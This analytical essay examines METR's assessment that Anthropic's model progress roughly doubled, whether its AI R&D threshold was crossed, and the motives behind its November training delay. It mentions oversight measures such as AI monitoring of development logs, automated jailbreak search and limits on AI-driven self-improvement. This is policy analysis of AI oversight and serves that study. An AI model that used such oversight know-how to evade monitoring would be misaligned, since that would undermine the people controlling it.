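METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models themselves.

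Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, which combines results from many tests into a single score so that models of very different ability can be placed on one scale. METR measured how quickly the scores rose. For unreleased models, it could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access, which isn't public. It then compared the rate of improvement after October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

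In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a probability distribution gives a slightly less than even chance that the true figure is above 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 decides whether a model crosses the threshold, but it is far too small to measure.

The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

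The baseline is another weak point. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, and a figure of 1.9 measured against an average period could be lower when measured against that rate. But the newest unreleased models also scored high, which makes a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

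METR considered more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how far this finding applies to more complex work. Much of the other evidence is secret. METR says that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also withheld its forecasts for future models, which is unfortunate because its determination depends on them.

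### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One reason is that experiments had become much quicker to set up. A researcher said that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them.

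Epoch AI found that progress since 2023 had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress without any automation of research. But reasoning models were already common well before October 2025, so they don't easily explain a further increase after that date.

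METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the speedup affects whether Anthropic had met its own definition. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The pace without AI would then be about 1.2, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.6. The policy's threshold is double the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, so on these figures the company doesn't meet it. If the true pace were 3, the multiple would be about 2.1, and it would. This may help explain why, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, although METR called a crossing plausible.

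Ajeya Cotra read the public report differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also explains why doubling progress requires a much larger change in how fast researchers work.

AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. In the policy's example, each normally contributes a threefold gain a year, so doubling the pace of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to speed up by 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

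Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, researchers must get four times as much done to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as much to triple it. Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI may be making researchers about ten times as fast.

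Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The match with Cotra's estimate is also less impressive than it looks, because that estimate depends on how much labour matters relative to computing power. If labour mattered only half as much, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times the labour instead of nine.

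### Whether the warning came in time

The threshold covered the right danger. Anthropic had a threshold for accelerated research years before it needed one, and had set out what evidence would show that it had been crossed. Its main policy had no such threshold for cyberattacks when they became its most urgent problem. Anthropic also declared the research threshold crossed when its best model was, by its own account, not close to replacing its researchers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the declaration came before any known harm.

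Anthropic's determination came late as a warning of the acceleration. METR dates the faster trend from October 2025, about a year earlier. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took 118 days to say so. Working 1.9 times as fast as before, the company would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months. The same delay in noticing covers more progress as research speeds up.

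Much of the delay arises because, as Anthropic acknowledged in its filing, much of what it knows about its pace "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers make a discovery, train a model with it, test the model and wait for enough later models to show that the trend has changed. The word "expect" in the threshold was meant to make that wait unnecessary, and in November it did, but only after the trend had been visible for some time.

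Outside experts did no better. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and around 1.7 in a later card. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by normal progress, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included. If so, nobody outside the company could have given the warning earlier.

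The next warning may be harder to get. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### What the policy required afterwards

Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to do very little that it wasn't already doing. Its policy lists plans next to the threshold, including unusually ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for threats, and systematic checks of its models' alignment. But Anthropic notes that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Most of the plans were Roadmap goals, and Anthropic had finished one of them, the automated search for jailbreaks, a month before the determination.

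Two stronger duties apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. The first is to get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. The second is its promise to delay development, which also depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards.

Anthropic judged that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, although its newest public model had not crossed the threshold. The threshold could therefore be met while no existing model was highly capable. The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which might include one it was about to train. But the conditions about competitors would still have to hold, and Anthropic had warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether they did.

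The outside review would have changed little, because METR had just reviewed the relevant section of the August report with access to the private version. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. In it, the company must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. These include security against top-tier states and controls that would prevent even the chief executive from misusing the models.

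A sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic had reached the level of ability it had spent three years preparing for, and that the policy then called for a report. In its November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### The delay of November 30

Twenty days later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

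In the preceding months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may matter more than the six-week delay, because those people will not go back to making models more capable when it ends.

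All of this went beyond what the policy clearly required. Anthropic had written only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its specific promises don't cover. But the delay's purposes, security and alignment, match the plans listed beside the threshold.

The delay is small compared with the acceleration. Even if it stopped all progress for six weeks, which it won't, the average pace over a year would fall only from about 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.7. The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors is also short. Amodei wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of what it recommends for everyone.

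### What led to the delay

A month before the announcement, Anthropic seemed unlikely to slow down on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October 26 filing to mean that the company would bring in outside evaluators but that any slowing of AI development would have to involve the whole industry. An explanation of the delay should therefore account for what changed in the next 35 days.

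METR's assessment and Anthropic's own determination both date from autumn 2026. METR finished its work on October 29 and published its report on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, so it must have seen the text before publication. Its statements to investors became more serious both before and after November 5. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote publicly that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. A company that had just confirmed such an acceleration would naturally want better security before training an even stronger model.

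This is suggestive evidence that the review affected the determination, and weaker evidence that it led to the delay. Anthropic already had all the data that METR studied, and had called a crossing plausible in a private report in August. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its successors as a leading concern. The first staff moves also seem to have begun before METR reported. The assessment may have settled an internal argument or confirmed what the leadership already believed. No public record shows anyone proposing the delay because of the assessment.

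Securities law explains the filings better than it explains the delay. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of a share prospectus, and companies often amend their filings in response to questions from the regulator. That could easily explain why Anthropic told investors something in November that it had kept out of its public Risk Report in August, but it would not explain moving more than 100 people to safety work.

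The sale of shares may have affected the timing, because Anthropic announced the delay only after trading had begun. Its shares then rose by about 7%, but the rise is hard to interpret because there were rumours that weekend of an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption. The founders also had some protection from impatient investors. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

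Outside criticism peaked in the same weeks. Nolan reports that days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. The criticism could have influenced when Anthropic made its announcement and what it emphasised, and the 14-day wait directly addresses the complaint about self-improvement. But the criticism can't have caused the staff moves that came before it.

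Pressure from employees could have started earlier. One speaker at the protest, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. If employees with similar worries persuaded the leadership, deliberation led to the delay, but the framework may have had little to do with it. People who work with a model every day can become worried about it without a threshold, though Risk Reports and a declared crossing would have given them something to cite.

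Amodei's own explanation was about legislation. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including speed limits on self-improvement, and described Anthropic's actions as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework". Amodei also called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. A company asking Congress to slow its industry is more persuasive if it has already slowed a little. That motive explains the public announcement and the trial of a shorter waiting period well. But a demonstration for lawmakers would not have needed so many senior staff, so Anthropic probably also thought it had real work to do before training the next model.

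The most likely explanation combines several of these. Anthropic's leaders were worried about acceleration by September, the measurements in October and November made it harder to wait for the rest of the industry, and the hope of legislation and pressure from critics determined when and how they acted. The threshold gave everyone a shared question to argue about. Judging how much more it contributed would require documents that Anthropic has not published, such as the first dated proposal for a delay and the reasons its author gave.

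The January decision will be easier to judge if Anthropic says beforehand what progress on security and alignment it would consider sufficient. Otherwise, outsiders will again have to guess at the reasons for the result.
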